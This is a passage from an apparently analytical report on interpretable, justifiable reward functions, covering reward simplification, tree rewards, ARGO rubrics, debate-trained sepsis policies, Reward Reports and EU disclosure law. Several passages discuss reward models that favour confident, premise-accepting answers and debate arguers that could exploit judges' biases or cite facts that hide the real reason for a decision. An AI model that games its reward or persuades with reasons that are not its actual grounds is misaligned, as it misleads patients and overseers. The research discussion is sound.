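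For example, the shuttle's potential could rise by 0.1 for each minute on the road and return to 0 when the trip ends. The rise cancels the penalty of 0.1 a minute, and the return to 0 subtracts the total penalty at the end. A 20-minute trip earns a reward of 0 at every step until the last, which earns 10 − 2 = 8. The best policy does not change, and the operator can describe the reward for a completed trip in one sentence: 10 points for arriving, minus a tenth of a point for each minute taken.

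The method worked well on hand-made rewards. In a grid with one goal square, Jenner and Gleave added confusing shaping terms to a simple reward, and the program recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy after simplification, though in a task where a simulated car has to get up a hill, they were clearer than the originals. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because their method had removed harmless shaping from the hand-made ones. If they are right, an operator who smoothed out the noise before showing the reward to the public would be hiding those errors.

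They judged the results from plots and didn't test whether other people understood them better. They warn that an algorithm may learn different policies from the original reward and the simplified one.

Developers can avoid some of this work by learning a readable reward function, such as a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to each step, and each path through the tests ends in a score. For the shuttle, the first test might be whether it hit anything, with a score of −100 if it did. If it didn't, the next test might be whether it passed within a metre of a cyclist, with a score of −5 if it did and −0.1 if it didn't.

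*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) learns tree-shaped reward functions from people's choices between behaviours. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the idea to flying and notes that a reader can trace the path through the tree behind every score. Each split in its trees tests only one variable, because rules that combine several are much harder to read. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) extends tree-shaped rewards to tasks with image inputs.

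Wehner and colleagues warn that readable forms can reduce performance, but *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) found that trees were broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks. Size may be the more serious problem. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 possible scores, and few residents would read them all. Trees also create sharp boundaries. In the shuttle's tree, a pass at 99 centimetres loses 5 points and one at 101 centimetres loses 0.1, which is hard to justify to cyclists. An ordinary tree will be easier to read for some tasks, and a reward machine, which tracks the stages of a task, for others.

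### Describing a system and predicting it

Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of whether someone has understood a reward function:

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes how the system makes decisions | Overlap with the true outcomes and their order of importance |
| Choosing outcomes | Picks the real outcomes from a longer list and gives them weights | The same overlap |
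| Choosing trajectories | Picks the trajectory that the system would rate highest | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Demonstrates the best trajectory | Its return, relative to the best possible return |

The overlap is the number of items in both the person's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number of different items in the two answers combined. The shuttle has three outcomes and three comparisons between their weights, so the correct answer has six items. Suppose a passenger mentions time, collisions and comfort, and adds that collisions matter more than time. Three of those four items are correct, and the two answers contain seven different items, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

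None of the tests measures whether people feel informed. In some earlier experiments, participants said whether an explanation was helpful, which is easier to measure but can't show whether they learned anything true.

Sanneman and Shah expected lists of outcomes to work best in simple settings and demonstrations of behaviour in complex ones, and their 2021 paper proposes an experiment to test this. Their later study, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compares a broad range of explanations in scenarios of varying complexity. According to Wehner and colleagues, this line of work tests how effective the explanations are and how much mental effort they take, but only for linear reward functions. The title of *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) refers to a trade-off between the two.

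Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people, mostly students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. Each person watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Fourteen times during the game, they predicted which object it would attack, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. A second group saw bars showing the expected points from each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

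People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also did significantly better than those who didn't. The same comparison for the maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086). The bars helped people notice things that are hard to see from behaviour alone. Only eight people realised that the agent expected penalties for attacks it would never make, and all eight had seen the bars.

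Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's actions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, at most a quarter of any group predicted it, which was worse than guessing. At one such point, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. They needed to know that the agent was paying attention to its own health, which the saliency maps could show.

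At three of the 14 points, people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw none made the best. Some of the people who saw both tried to use all the information, while people without explanations relied on simple rules such as "attack the weakest enemy". The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

So the group that described the agent best was sometimes the worst at predicting it. An operator that checks its explanations by asking residents to repeat them back could easily miss this. It should also show residents a few new situations, including some where the shuttle does something surprising, and ask them what the shuttle will do. The game was simple and the agent had at most four options at each point, so the gap between describing and predicting might be wider for real traffic.

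Other evidence on saliency maps is not encouraging. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's actions equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers use the maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test.

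### Turning a reward model into a readable rubric

The reward models behind chatbots learn from very large numbers of human choices, and their developers often don't know what the models reward. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, March 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method for finding out. ARGO trains one language model to write a rubric that makes a second one, the judge, agree with the reward model.

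Training repeats four steps. The writer produces candidate rubrics. The judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and the program measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched best. Finally, the program revises the writer's instructions based on what worked.

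The measure of mismatch is

average of KL(reward model's probability that A is better, judge's probability that A is better)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives answer A a 73% chance of being better, a rubric that leads the judge to 70% adds only about 0.002, while one that leads it to 50% adds 0.11. The rubric therefore has to lead the judge to a probability close to the reward model's, as well as to the same ranking of the answers.

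Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to reward models trained on choices by two groups: a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, and experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The general population's rubric put relevance and concrete results first, with concrete results "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The experts' rubric put more emphasis on accuracy and short, direct answers. Part of the difference may come from the prompts and answers, which weren't the same for both groups. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout, even though its buttons didn't work.

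A developer would want to know about faults like these before training. It is harder to tell how faithfully a rubric represents the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues measured this by how often the judge and the reward model chose the same answer in pairs that ARGO hadn't trained on. For the general population, they agreed about 76% of the time. Training on the users' own choices instead gave about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than the reward model's scores.

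Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so 76% shows that the rubric captures something real. But the judge still picks a different answer in about one pair in four. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that learned rubrics can serve as an "auditable spec" for what training rewards. That seems too strong at this level of agreement, because an operator who published such a rubric would be describing only part of what training rewards.

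Average agreement can also hide a rare fault like the one in the car wash. If the reward model badly overrates one kind of answer that appears in 1% of the pairs, a rubric that misses the fault loses at most one percentage point of agreement.

The rubrics may also omit how much each criterion counts relative to the others. Midway through training, a rubric for the experts' reward model gave 30% of the marks to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy and 5% to safety. Later rubrics matched the reward model better but dropped most of the explicit weights, leaving the judge to combine the criteria. Someone who wanted to dispute how much accuracy counts against confidence would have no stated weight to challenge.

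Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that a single rubric may be too coarse for tasks as varied as sales reports and legal documents. They also don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric would remove the behaviour. Testing this would be the most useful test for public accountability, because people who object to a criterion want the system to change.

### Naming what the system is unsure about

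An explanation can also help people correct a reward function while the system is still learning it. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug and moves it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes a system that looks for outcomes that vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which one it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations.

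Twelve people who knew the robot's objectives gave demonstrations to a real robot arm. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the outcome.

| Guidance | Change in the learned reward's performance | Workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
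| Named the uncertain outcome | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Performance is on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories, so naming the outcome improved the learned reward by about 2% of that gap. The difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant, but it depended on how the program used the demonstrations. When the robot had named an outcome, the program assumed that people had paid attention to it and let the new demonstrations influence that outcome's weight more. Without this adjustment, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the outcome. When the program applied the adjustment to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly.

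The message did change what people paid attention to. Most of those who saw it reported emphasising the named outcome, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Yet equal numbers preferred each kind of guidance, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by how much people like it. Workload didn't differ significantly.

*Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October by the same researchers, keeps the message but asks people to choose between two trajectories instead of giving another demonstration. It also changes the program's starting estimates to keep what it learned from the demonstrations about the other outcomes and assume nothing about the uncertain one. In a study with 12 people, the message and the new starting estimates each improved the learned reward significantly, and worked best together. The message also reduced workload from about 25 to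 17 on a scale of 0 to 100. People found the questions easier and their purpose clearer, but they didn't feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn.

In both studies with people, the robot always named the right outcome because the researchers supplied it. In October they also started from simulated demonstrations. A real system will sometimes name the wrong outcome, and neither study shows how people would respond.

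In the October paper's simulations, answers that focused on one uncertain outcome improved the learned reward at first, but performance declined as more answers came in. The answers contained no information about how to balance that outcome against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named outcome. If the shuttle's operator asked residents to concentrate on close passes, it would soon learn that they prefer a wider gap, but it would still have to ask how many minutes of delay that gap is worth.

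## Training a system to make decisions it can back with evidence

A doctor who has to approve a dose for a patient needs evidence about that patient, not only a description of the reward function. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, train a system to prefer treatments that this kind of evidence supports by making the strength of the evidence part of the reward.

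The test case is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. Every four hours, the system picks one of 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The patient's state consists of 44 features, such as age, heart rate and urine output.

### How a debate becomes a reward

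The method starts with a baseline policy trained only on medical outcomes. For a given patient, it then compares the treatment taken with the one the baseline would choose. Two programs, called arguers, each defend one of these treatments. Both have access to all 44 features, and they take turns citing one feature and its value, without repeats, until they have cited six in total. A judge model then scores each treatment using only those six facts.

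In a hypothetical case, the treatment taken is a vasopressor with little fluid, while the baseline chooses a large dose of fluid. One arguer supports the vasopressor by citing low blood pressure, low oxygen saturation and the large amount of fluid the patient has retained. The other supports the fluid by citing a fast heart rate, low urine output and high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. If the judge gives the vasopressor the higher score, the treatment taken wins the debate.

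The reward for the step is

r = (1 − λ)r_e + λr_d

Here r_e is the environment reward, which measures how the patient does. The debate reward r_d is 5 if the treatment taken wins, −5 if the baseline's treatment wins, and 0 if the two treatments are the same. The debate coefficient λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the debate counts.

Most of the environment reward comes at the end, when the system receives 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Before that, the reward depends mainly on the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as organs fail, and on lactate, a substance in the blood that is usually higher in sepsis because tissues are short of oxygen. Each one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.125, and a change in lactate adds −2 × tanh(change), which lies between −2 and 2.

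Suppose SOFA rises from 8 to 9 and lactate rises by 0.5. Then

r_e = −0.125 − 2 × tanh(0.5) ≈ −1.05

With λ = 0.25, winning the debate makes the total reward 0.75 × (−1.05) + 0.25 × 5 ≈ 0.46. The last column of this table compares debates with deaths, ignoring the discount factor:

| λ | Reward if the treatment taken wins | Reward if the baseline's wins | Debates won instead of lost that offset one death |
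|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.05 | −1.05 | No number is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | −2.04 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | −3.02 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.49 | −4.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | Deaths don't count |

An average patient's record has 13 steps, so at λ = 0.25 a policy could in principle win enough debates to offset the penalty for a death. This does no harm as long as the judge favours treatments that keep patients alive. If the judge makes mistakes, λ determines how many lives the policy may sacrifice to win debates.

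### Training the judge and the arguers

The judge uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from pairs of treatments in which the better justified one is labeled. During training, it sees six features picked at random.

The arguers play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An arguer trained alone looks for the six facts that most favour its treatment. In a debate, it does better with facts that still favour its treatment after the opponent has replied. In one version of the training, an arguer plays against a copy of itself. In the other, called maxmin, the main arguer trains for 4,000 steps, then its opponent trains against it for 100,000 steps, and the cycle repeats 500 times. The opponent's long training forces the main arguer to learn to defend itself.

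Sukovic and Radanovic want the evidence to include the key information behind the decision, to be short enough for a person to consider, and to still support the decision when more facts come out. The six-fact limit keeps the evidence short, and the opponent tests whether it still supports the decision, but the game doesn't directly test whether the decision was based on those facts.

### What the sepsis experiment found

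The experiment used the hospital records of 18,585 patients, just over 6% of whom died. Sukovic and Radanovic measured how often the judge picked the treatment labelled as better justified, which guessing would do 50% of the time. They also trained opponents, called "confusers", solely to make the judge pick the other treatment.

| Source of the facts | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy against a confuser |
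|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65% | Not tested |
| SHAP | About 70% | Not tested |
| Arguer trained alone | Near 90% | 38% |
| Arguers trained in debate | Near 90% | About 85% |

SHAP is a standard method that ranks features by how much each contributed to a model's output. Here it supplied the six top-ranked features.

The drop to 38% is the best argument for training in debate. An arguer trained without an opponent chose facts that stopped being persuasive once the confuser added three more. In that test, the arguer had to present all three of its facts first. Sukovic and Radanovic let another arguer trained alone take turns with its confuser, which might seem fairer, but that arguer did even worse.

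The near-90% figure is less impressive than it looks because every arguer defended the treatment with the better label, and a skilled arguer for the wrong treatment might also win often. The 85% figure is more informative because each side had an arguer and the better-labelled treatment still usually won.

Shorter debates worked too. With four facts, the judge's accuracy was about 59% when the facts were picked at random and almost 90% when the debaters chose them.

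As λ grew, the new policy chose the same treatment as the baseline less often, falling from about 49% of the time at λ = 0.25 to about 35% at λ = 1. Where they differed, the judge increasingly favoured the new policy's choice. Sukovic and Radanovic report a trade-off between this preference and estimated patient outcomes, though they describe even the policy trained only on debates as competitive. In their conference slides, they conclude that a "moderate" amount of the debate reward is enough to produce policies that the judge strongly prefers.

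Policies trained with a judge that saw all 44 features agreed with the labels about as often as the debate-trained policies did. Their estimated outcomes were similar at low λ but better at higher λ, so limiting the judge to six facts seems to worsen outcomes when the policy relies heavily on the judge's verdicts.

### How far to trust these results

Sukovic and Radanovic made the labels without having anyone judge the debates. They assumed that a human judge would always prefer the treatment the clinician had given, and paired it with another treatment, usually chosen at random from the other 24. Telling a clinician's choice from a random one is easier than telling it from a close alternative, which is the comparison a doctor would more often want help with. The judge was less accurate when they used neighbouring doses instead.

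The assumption also affects what the system learns from the debate reward. The training data contain only treatments that clinicians gave, so the debate at each recorded step compares the clinician's treatment with the baseline's. A perfect judge would give the clinician's treatment 5 points whenever the two differed. The debate reward therefore largely rewards agreement with clinicians, and λ balances that against the measured outcomes.

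Clinicians' decisions are a sensible place to start, but they aren't always right. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these decisions vary with expertise and hospital protocol, and that treating them as close to optimal is often wrong. *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 method, is likewise designed to learn from imperfect clinical decisions. A hospital that believed its clinicians were always right could train a system to copy them and wouldn't need a debate.

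The judge's preference for the new policies is also weak evidence in their favour, because training rewarded them for satisfying this judge. Independent doctors who saw the same facts might disagree with the judge.

The outcomes are estimates too, since no patient received a treatment that these policies chose. The method, weighted importance sampling, averages the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose treatment was closer to what the policy would have recommended. In its simplest form, it uses only patients whose treatment matches at every step. Suppose a policy matches 70% of clinicians' decisions, independently at each step. It would match all 13 steps for about 1% of patients, or roughly 27 people in a test set of about 2,790. At a death rate of 6%, one or two of them would have died. That is too few deaths to distinguish a slightly safer policy from a slightly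 more dangerous one.

Sukovic and Radanovic also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the ones their policies recommended. This is encouraging, but patients who got unusual doses may have died more often because they were sicker. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that their records only partly capture. The pattern also appeared for every policy tested, including the baseline, so it is weak evidence that the debate itself helped.

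### Whether the cited facts drove the decision

The policy picks a treatment using all 44 features. The arguers then pick six facts to persuade the judge, and these need not be the facts the policy's choice depended on. If the policy had raised a fluid dose mainly because of the patient's age, the arguer could still win by citing blood pressure and urine output.

SHAP is designed to identify the features that influenced the policy, while the arguers were trained specifically to persuade this judge. Their higher accuracy in the comparison therefore shows that their facts were more persuasive, not that SHAP was wrong about what influenced the treatment.

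Sukovic and Radanovic reply to this kind of concern in two ways. They argue that a debate, unlike methods such as SHAP, can adapt to what people accept as good evidence, because the judge is trained on people's preferences. They also note that the judge that saw all 44 features gave similar results, which suggests that the six facts contain most of what matters for comparing the treatments. But a fact can be highly relevant to whether a treatment is right without being the reason the policy chose it.

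Some philosophers think this gap is acceptable. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act is right. They say that an explanation needs motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. They compare this to an appeal court, where the judge assesses whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound and doesn't try to find out what the trial judge was thinking. On this view, six good medical reasons for a treatment could justify it however the policy arrived at it.

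Babic and colleagues allow an exception if there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. A debate could hide a reason of that kind. In another of their examples, an otherwise fair system for allocating organs marks down patients who drive red sports cars. An arguer defending that system could cite a patient's age and kidney function and never mention the car. Reviewing one decision at a time would probably miss the problem, but comparing outcomes across many patients could reveal it. They recommend looking at outcomes as well as the process.

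They are also sceptical about automating justification, since the facts a model learns from can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. The debate judge has this limitation because it learns from the treatments clinicians gave to patients with certain readings. Its verdict comes with six numbers but no explanation of why they support the treatment. A doctor can supply that reasoning, but a patient usually can't. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiable AI is more useful than transparent AI to people who want to challenge a decision. To help a patient do that, the justification would have to include the reasoning as well as the readings.

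A hospital could test whether the cited facts mattered to the policy by changing those six values, leaving the other 38 alone, and checking whether the recommended treatment stays the same. If it does, the cited facts probably weren't decisive, although the policy might have inferred the same information from related features. The hospital could then tell the doctor whether the policy based its choice on those facts or whether they only support it.

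Sukovic and Radanovic warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, especially when they are short of time, and that different people will disagree about which treatment is better justified. The arguers could learn to exploit such biases, or somebody could use them to deceive. They also note that features of a patient's state are an easy choice of evidence, but that it is harder to say what should count as an argument elsewhere. They suggest past cases for other decision problems, and sentences or references for systems that write text.

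### Which outcomes the sepsis reward should count

A doctor could accept all six facts and still object to the environment reward. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) describes significant ambiguity about which reward is best for critically ill patients, and published systems use quite different rewards.

The simplest reward function counts only whether the patient survives. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that such rewards are less prone to misspecification, but that a system needs more data to learn from them. Designers also have to choose when to measure survival. Researchers have used survival to the end of intensive care, to 90 days and to a year after admission, and a treatment that helps a patient leave intensive care might not help them live another year.

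*medR* (2026) argues against training on survival at all, because a strong patient can survive poor care and a very sick one can die despite the best care. In its tests, the survival-only reward led to the lowest return for both sepsis and ventilation. The paper instead proposes rewarding improvements in the patient's condition and using survival to check the resulting policy. This is a good argument about what a system can learn from noisy data, but it isn't evidence that patients care more about their readings than about staying alive.

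Many researchers therefore add organ-failure scores to survival, as Sukovic and Radanovic do. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA because clinicians can interpret it and because it suits a series of treatments better than a single final outcome does. But someone then has to decide how much a SOFA point is worth. In Sukovic and Radanovic's reward, the 30-point gap between survival and death equals 240 one-point rises in SOFA. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives 25 for survival, −25 for death and −1 for each one-point rise, so the gap equals 50 rises. Relative to death, a rise therefore counts nearly five times as much as in Sukovic and Radanovic's reward, even before the 2022 paper's additional penalty of 0.1 at each step for every point of the current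 score.

The weights that Sukovic and Radanovic used come from earlier work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) explains that its weights were meant to keep the rewards during treatment from outweighing the final one. It applied tanh to changes in lactate because the largest were much bigger than the average. These are reasonable engineering concerns, but they don't explain why a SOFA point should count for 0.125.

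The tanh also lets a sudden rise in lactate followed by a slow fall increase the total reward. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2 × tanh(4) ≈ 2.0, and the falls add 4 × 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 6.1. The patient ends up at the original lactate level, but the reward has risen by about 4.1 points. A patient whose lactate never moved would get nothing from this term, and a patient whose SOFA score fell from 24 to 0 would gain only 3 points from the SOFA changes. Few doctors would agree that a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery is better than no deterioration. A policy could exploit this only if some treatment produces that pattern, but the ranking is wrong either way.

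A misprint in Sukovic and Radanovic's appendix could also mislead anyone checking these weights. The formula there multiplies the change in SOFA by the lactate weight of −2, whereas the 2017 formula gives that change its own weight. As printed, each SOFA point would count 16 times as much as the intended 0.125.

### How the choice changes treatment

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained policies on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients. One reward measured how each step changed the predicted odds of death within 30 days, an approach they took from *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The other rewards combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, in varying proportions.

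All the longer-term rewards led to more frequent high doses of fluid, and with one of them the policy recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. The longer-term policies also varied more when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. So a hospital that switched to a longer-term goal, which sounds more like what patients want, could get a more aggressive and less predictable system.

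Choices other than the reward also mattered. Making a decision every four hours instead of every hour increased the use of vasopressors by 40%. Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state raised the average recommended doses of both vasopressors and fluid, with fluid doses rising by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. Lu and colleagues also found that policies with similar estimated values could treat patients very differently. A hospital can't defend a dose by citing the reward alone if a seemingly minor technical decision would have changed the dose.

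Tan and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by keeping the algorithm and its settings the same. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays and compared four rewards: survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, survival with an early-warning score based on vital signs, and a reward learned from discharge summaries. For the learned reward, a language model scored each patient's course from 1 to 5, and a reward model learned to rank the courses in the same order.

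Departing from a policy's recommendations was almost equally strongly associated with dying in hospital whether the policy's reward was survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, or the learned reward. The policies differed much more on recovery and the amount of treatment. The learned reward's policy had the strongest link with days alive and free of organ support. Each standard deviation of distance from its recommendations was associated with 0.84 fewer such days in the first week. Closer agreement with it was also associated with lower doses of fluid and vasopressors than closer agreement with the other policies. The pattern held, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

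These are associations in past records, so they don't show that the learned reward would help patients recover. But they suggest that a hospital comparing rewards only by mortality could miss differences that patients would notice, such as time on a ventilator.

Learning from discharge summaries doesn't remove the value judgements, either. The language model's instructions assign 1 to an abrupt death that better care might have prevented, 2 to a prolonged or inevitable death, and 3 to survival with severe lasting harm or a move to hospice care. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but the model and the clinicians all used the same scale. A patient could object to the scale itself if they would rather die quickly than after weeks of failing treatment, or if they think some kinds of survival are worse than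 death.

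## Recording the reward and opening it to challenge

A patient can object to a scale like that one only if the hospital has written it down. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard document, the Reward Report, that sets out what a system is optimising and why. The operator updates the report for as long as the system runs.

### A Reward Report, section by section

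In one of the paper's worked examples, California's transport department, Caltrans, runs a traffic controller at a freeway exit in Oakland. The controller advises self-driving cars how fast to accelerate and which lane to use, so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic for everyone. The deployment is hypothetical, but it builds on real research with a simulator called Project Flow.

| Section | What the operator records | The freeway example |
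|---|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Project Flow's developers built it, and Caltrans has had it on trial since January 2021 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | The reward covers speed and following distance, and officials also watch throughput and congestion |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, what explanations they get, and how they can contest decisions | Two city departments can contest its performance every six weeks |
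| Implementation | The source of the weights, the algorithm, the data and the measurements | A neural network, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step of 0.2 seconds |
| Evaluation | The tests, and the standard the system has to meet | Simulated traffic, compared with conditions before the system arrived |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | A review every six weeks or after any collision or near miss, and six log entries so far |

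The reward at each step is

r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α × (sum of the shortfalls in following distance)

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic, v_des is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and α is 0.1. If a car that the system advises is less than 1 second behind the vehicle in front, its shortfall is the difference between that gap and 1 second. Suppose traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten of these cars are half a second behind the vehicle in front. The reward is then 25 − 5 − 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 19.5. The tailgating lowers the reward by 0.5, the same as slowing the traffic by 0.5 metres per second (1.8 km/h).

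Publishing the formula lets a driver who finds this too lenient object to a particular number. But the report gives her little to argue with, because its entry on how the designers chose the weights records that stakeholders agreed on them, but not why α is 0.1.

The formula also has no separate penalty for a collision. A collision ends the simulated run, so the controller loses whatever it would have earned in the rest of the hour. In free-flowing traffic, the loss is about 25,000 points near the start of a run and about 125 points one second before the end. It would be hard to justify penalising a collision less because it happens later in the run.

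The report also contains plain mistakes. It gives 1,800 as the number of 0.2-second steps in a 3,600-second run, when the correct number is 18,000. It also dates a problem with diesel vehicles to version 0.3 in one place and version 0.4 in another. These mistakes are harmless in an invented example, but an auditor trying to reproduce a real system would need to know which figure the engineers used.

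### Why the report has to change after deployment

The diesel problem shows how a log of changes can help officials trace a problem to its cause. In April 2021, Caltrans officials noticed that the controller behaved differently around diesel vehicles. They began to monitor those vehicles but didn't change the reward, because accidents and drivers' complaints hadn't increased. In May, they recorded that far fewer diesel vehicles were using the exit. In June, residents of neighbouring Emeryville complained about noise and pollution from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials looked back through the log, worked out that the controller was discouraging diesel vehicles from using the exit, and set up a task force.

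This harm would have been hard to find by testing before deployment, because it occurred on streets outside the simulation. Gilbert and colleagues call such effects exogenous feedback, where the surroundings change in response to the system. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) gives another example, in which a news recommender rewarded for clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. The same reward function then encourages more harmful behaviour.

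The example also shows that keeping a log isn't enough. Officials had recorded the cause ten weeks before the emergency meeting, but the reward still hadn't changed by the last entry. Emeryville's residents had no formal way to object, since only departments in Oakland and Berkeley could contest the system's performance.

### Whether anyone has adopted it

No company or public agency appears to have adopted the template for a system it runs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI presented the worked examples as illustrations and described workshops where researchers could draft their own. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one report from the published history of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. According to the report, the site ranks films by 0.9 times their rank on predicted rating plus 0.1 times their rank on recent popularity. The site added popularity later, and the stated reason for the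 mix is evidence that it improved users' satisfaction.

The report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, comes closest to adoption because Meta's designers helped the researchers with the report. But its entries on measurement and engineering tricks are blank. Meta hadn't made public how often it would retrain the chatbot, or specified what would trigger a review. Users could directly contest the chatbot's behaviour only by voting down a message and commenting on it.

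*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* proposes an "evidence card" that lists every component of the reward, its scale and timing, and the stakeholders who helped choose it. The card also requires at least one test of what happens when the important weights or the time horizon change. This test would be a useful addition to a Reward Report because it shows which numbers are worth contesting.

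Another gap is that a Reward Report can't by itself track a system's performance on key measures over time, as Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) point out in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*. They suggest sorting users' comments into standard categories and feeding them into each new version. They also draw a warning from environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write since 1970. These were meant to inform decisions about large projects, but they often became justifications for the projects' effects. A Reward Report written after the engineers have settled on their weights could likewise become a justification for those weights.

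### What European law requires

The European Union has the most specific legal duties to disclose what a system optimises, in its AI Act and its Digital Services Act.

| Provision | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk AI systems | What the system is designed to optimise for, how much the different parameters matter, and the reasons for key design choices | Regulators |
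| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions | The system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected, on request |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | The main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance | Everyone, in the terms and conditions |

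Article 27 has applied since February 2024, but most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. Article 86 covers only the listed uses, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

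These duties leave out many of the people in this report's examples. The bank that refused a loan would have to explain the system's role to the applicant, but the sepsis patient would probably have no such right under Article 86, because medical devices fall under a different part of the Act. The shuttle's passengers would have even less protection, because most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which the EU regulates mainly through separate approval rules.

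Annex IV comes close to requiring a justified reward function, because providers must document both the objective and the reasons for their design choices. But it doesn't explicitly require them to record the weights or the discount factor. A provider could truthfully write that its system optimises "safe and punctual travel" whether the collision penalty was 100 or 800,000. The public also has no general right to see the documentation.

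Experience in China suggests this danger is real. Companies there must file descriptions of their algorithms with the government. Mehta and colleagues cite two scholars who read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it.

### What X published

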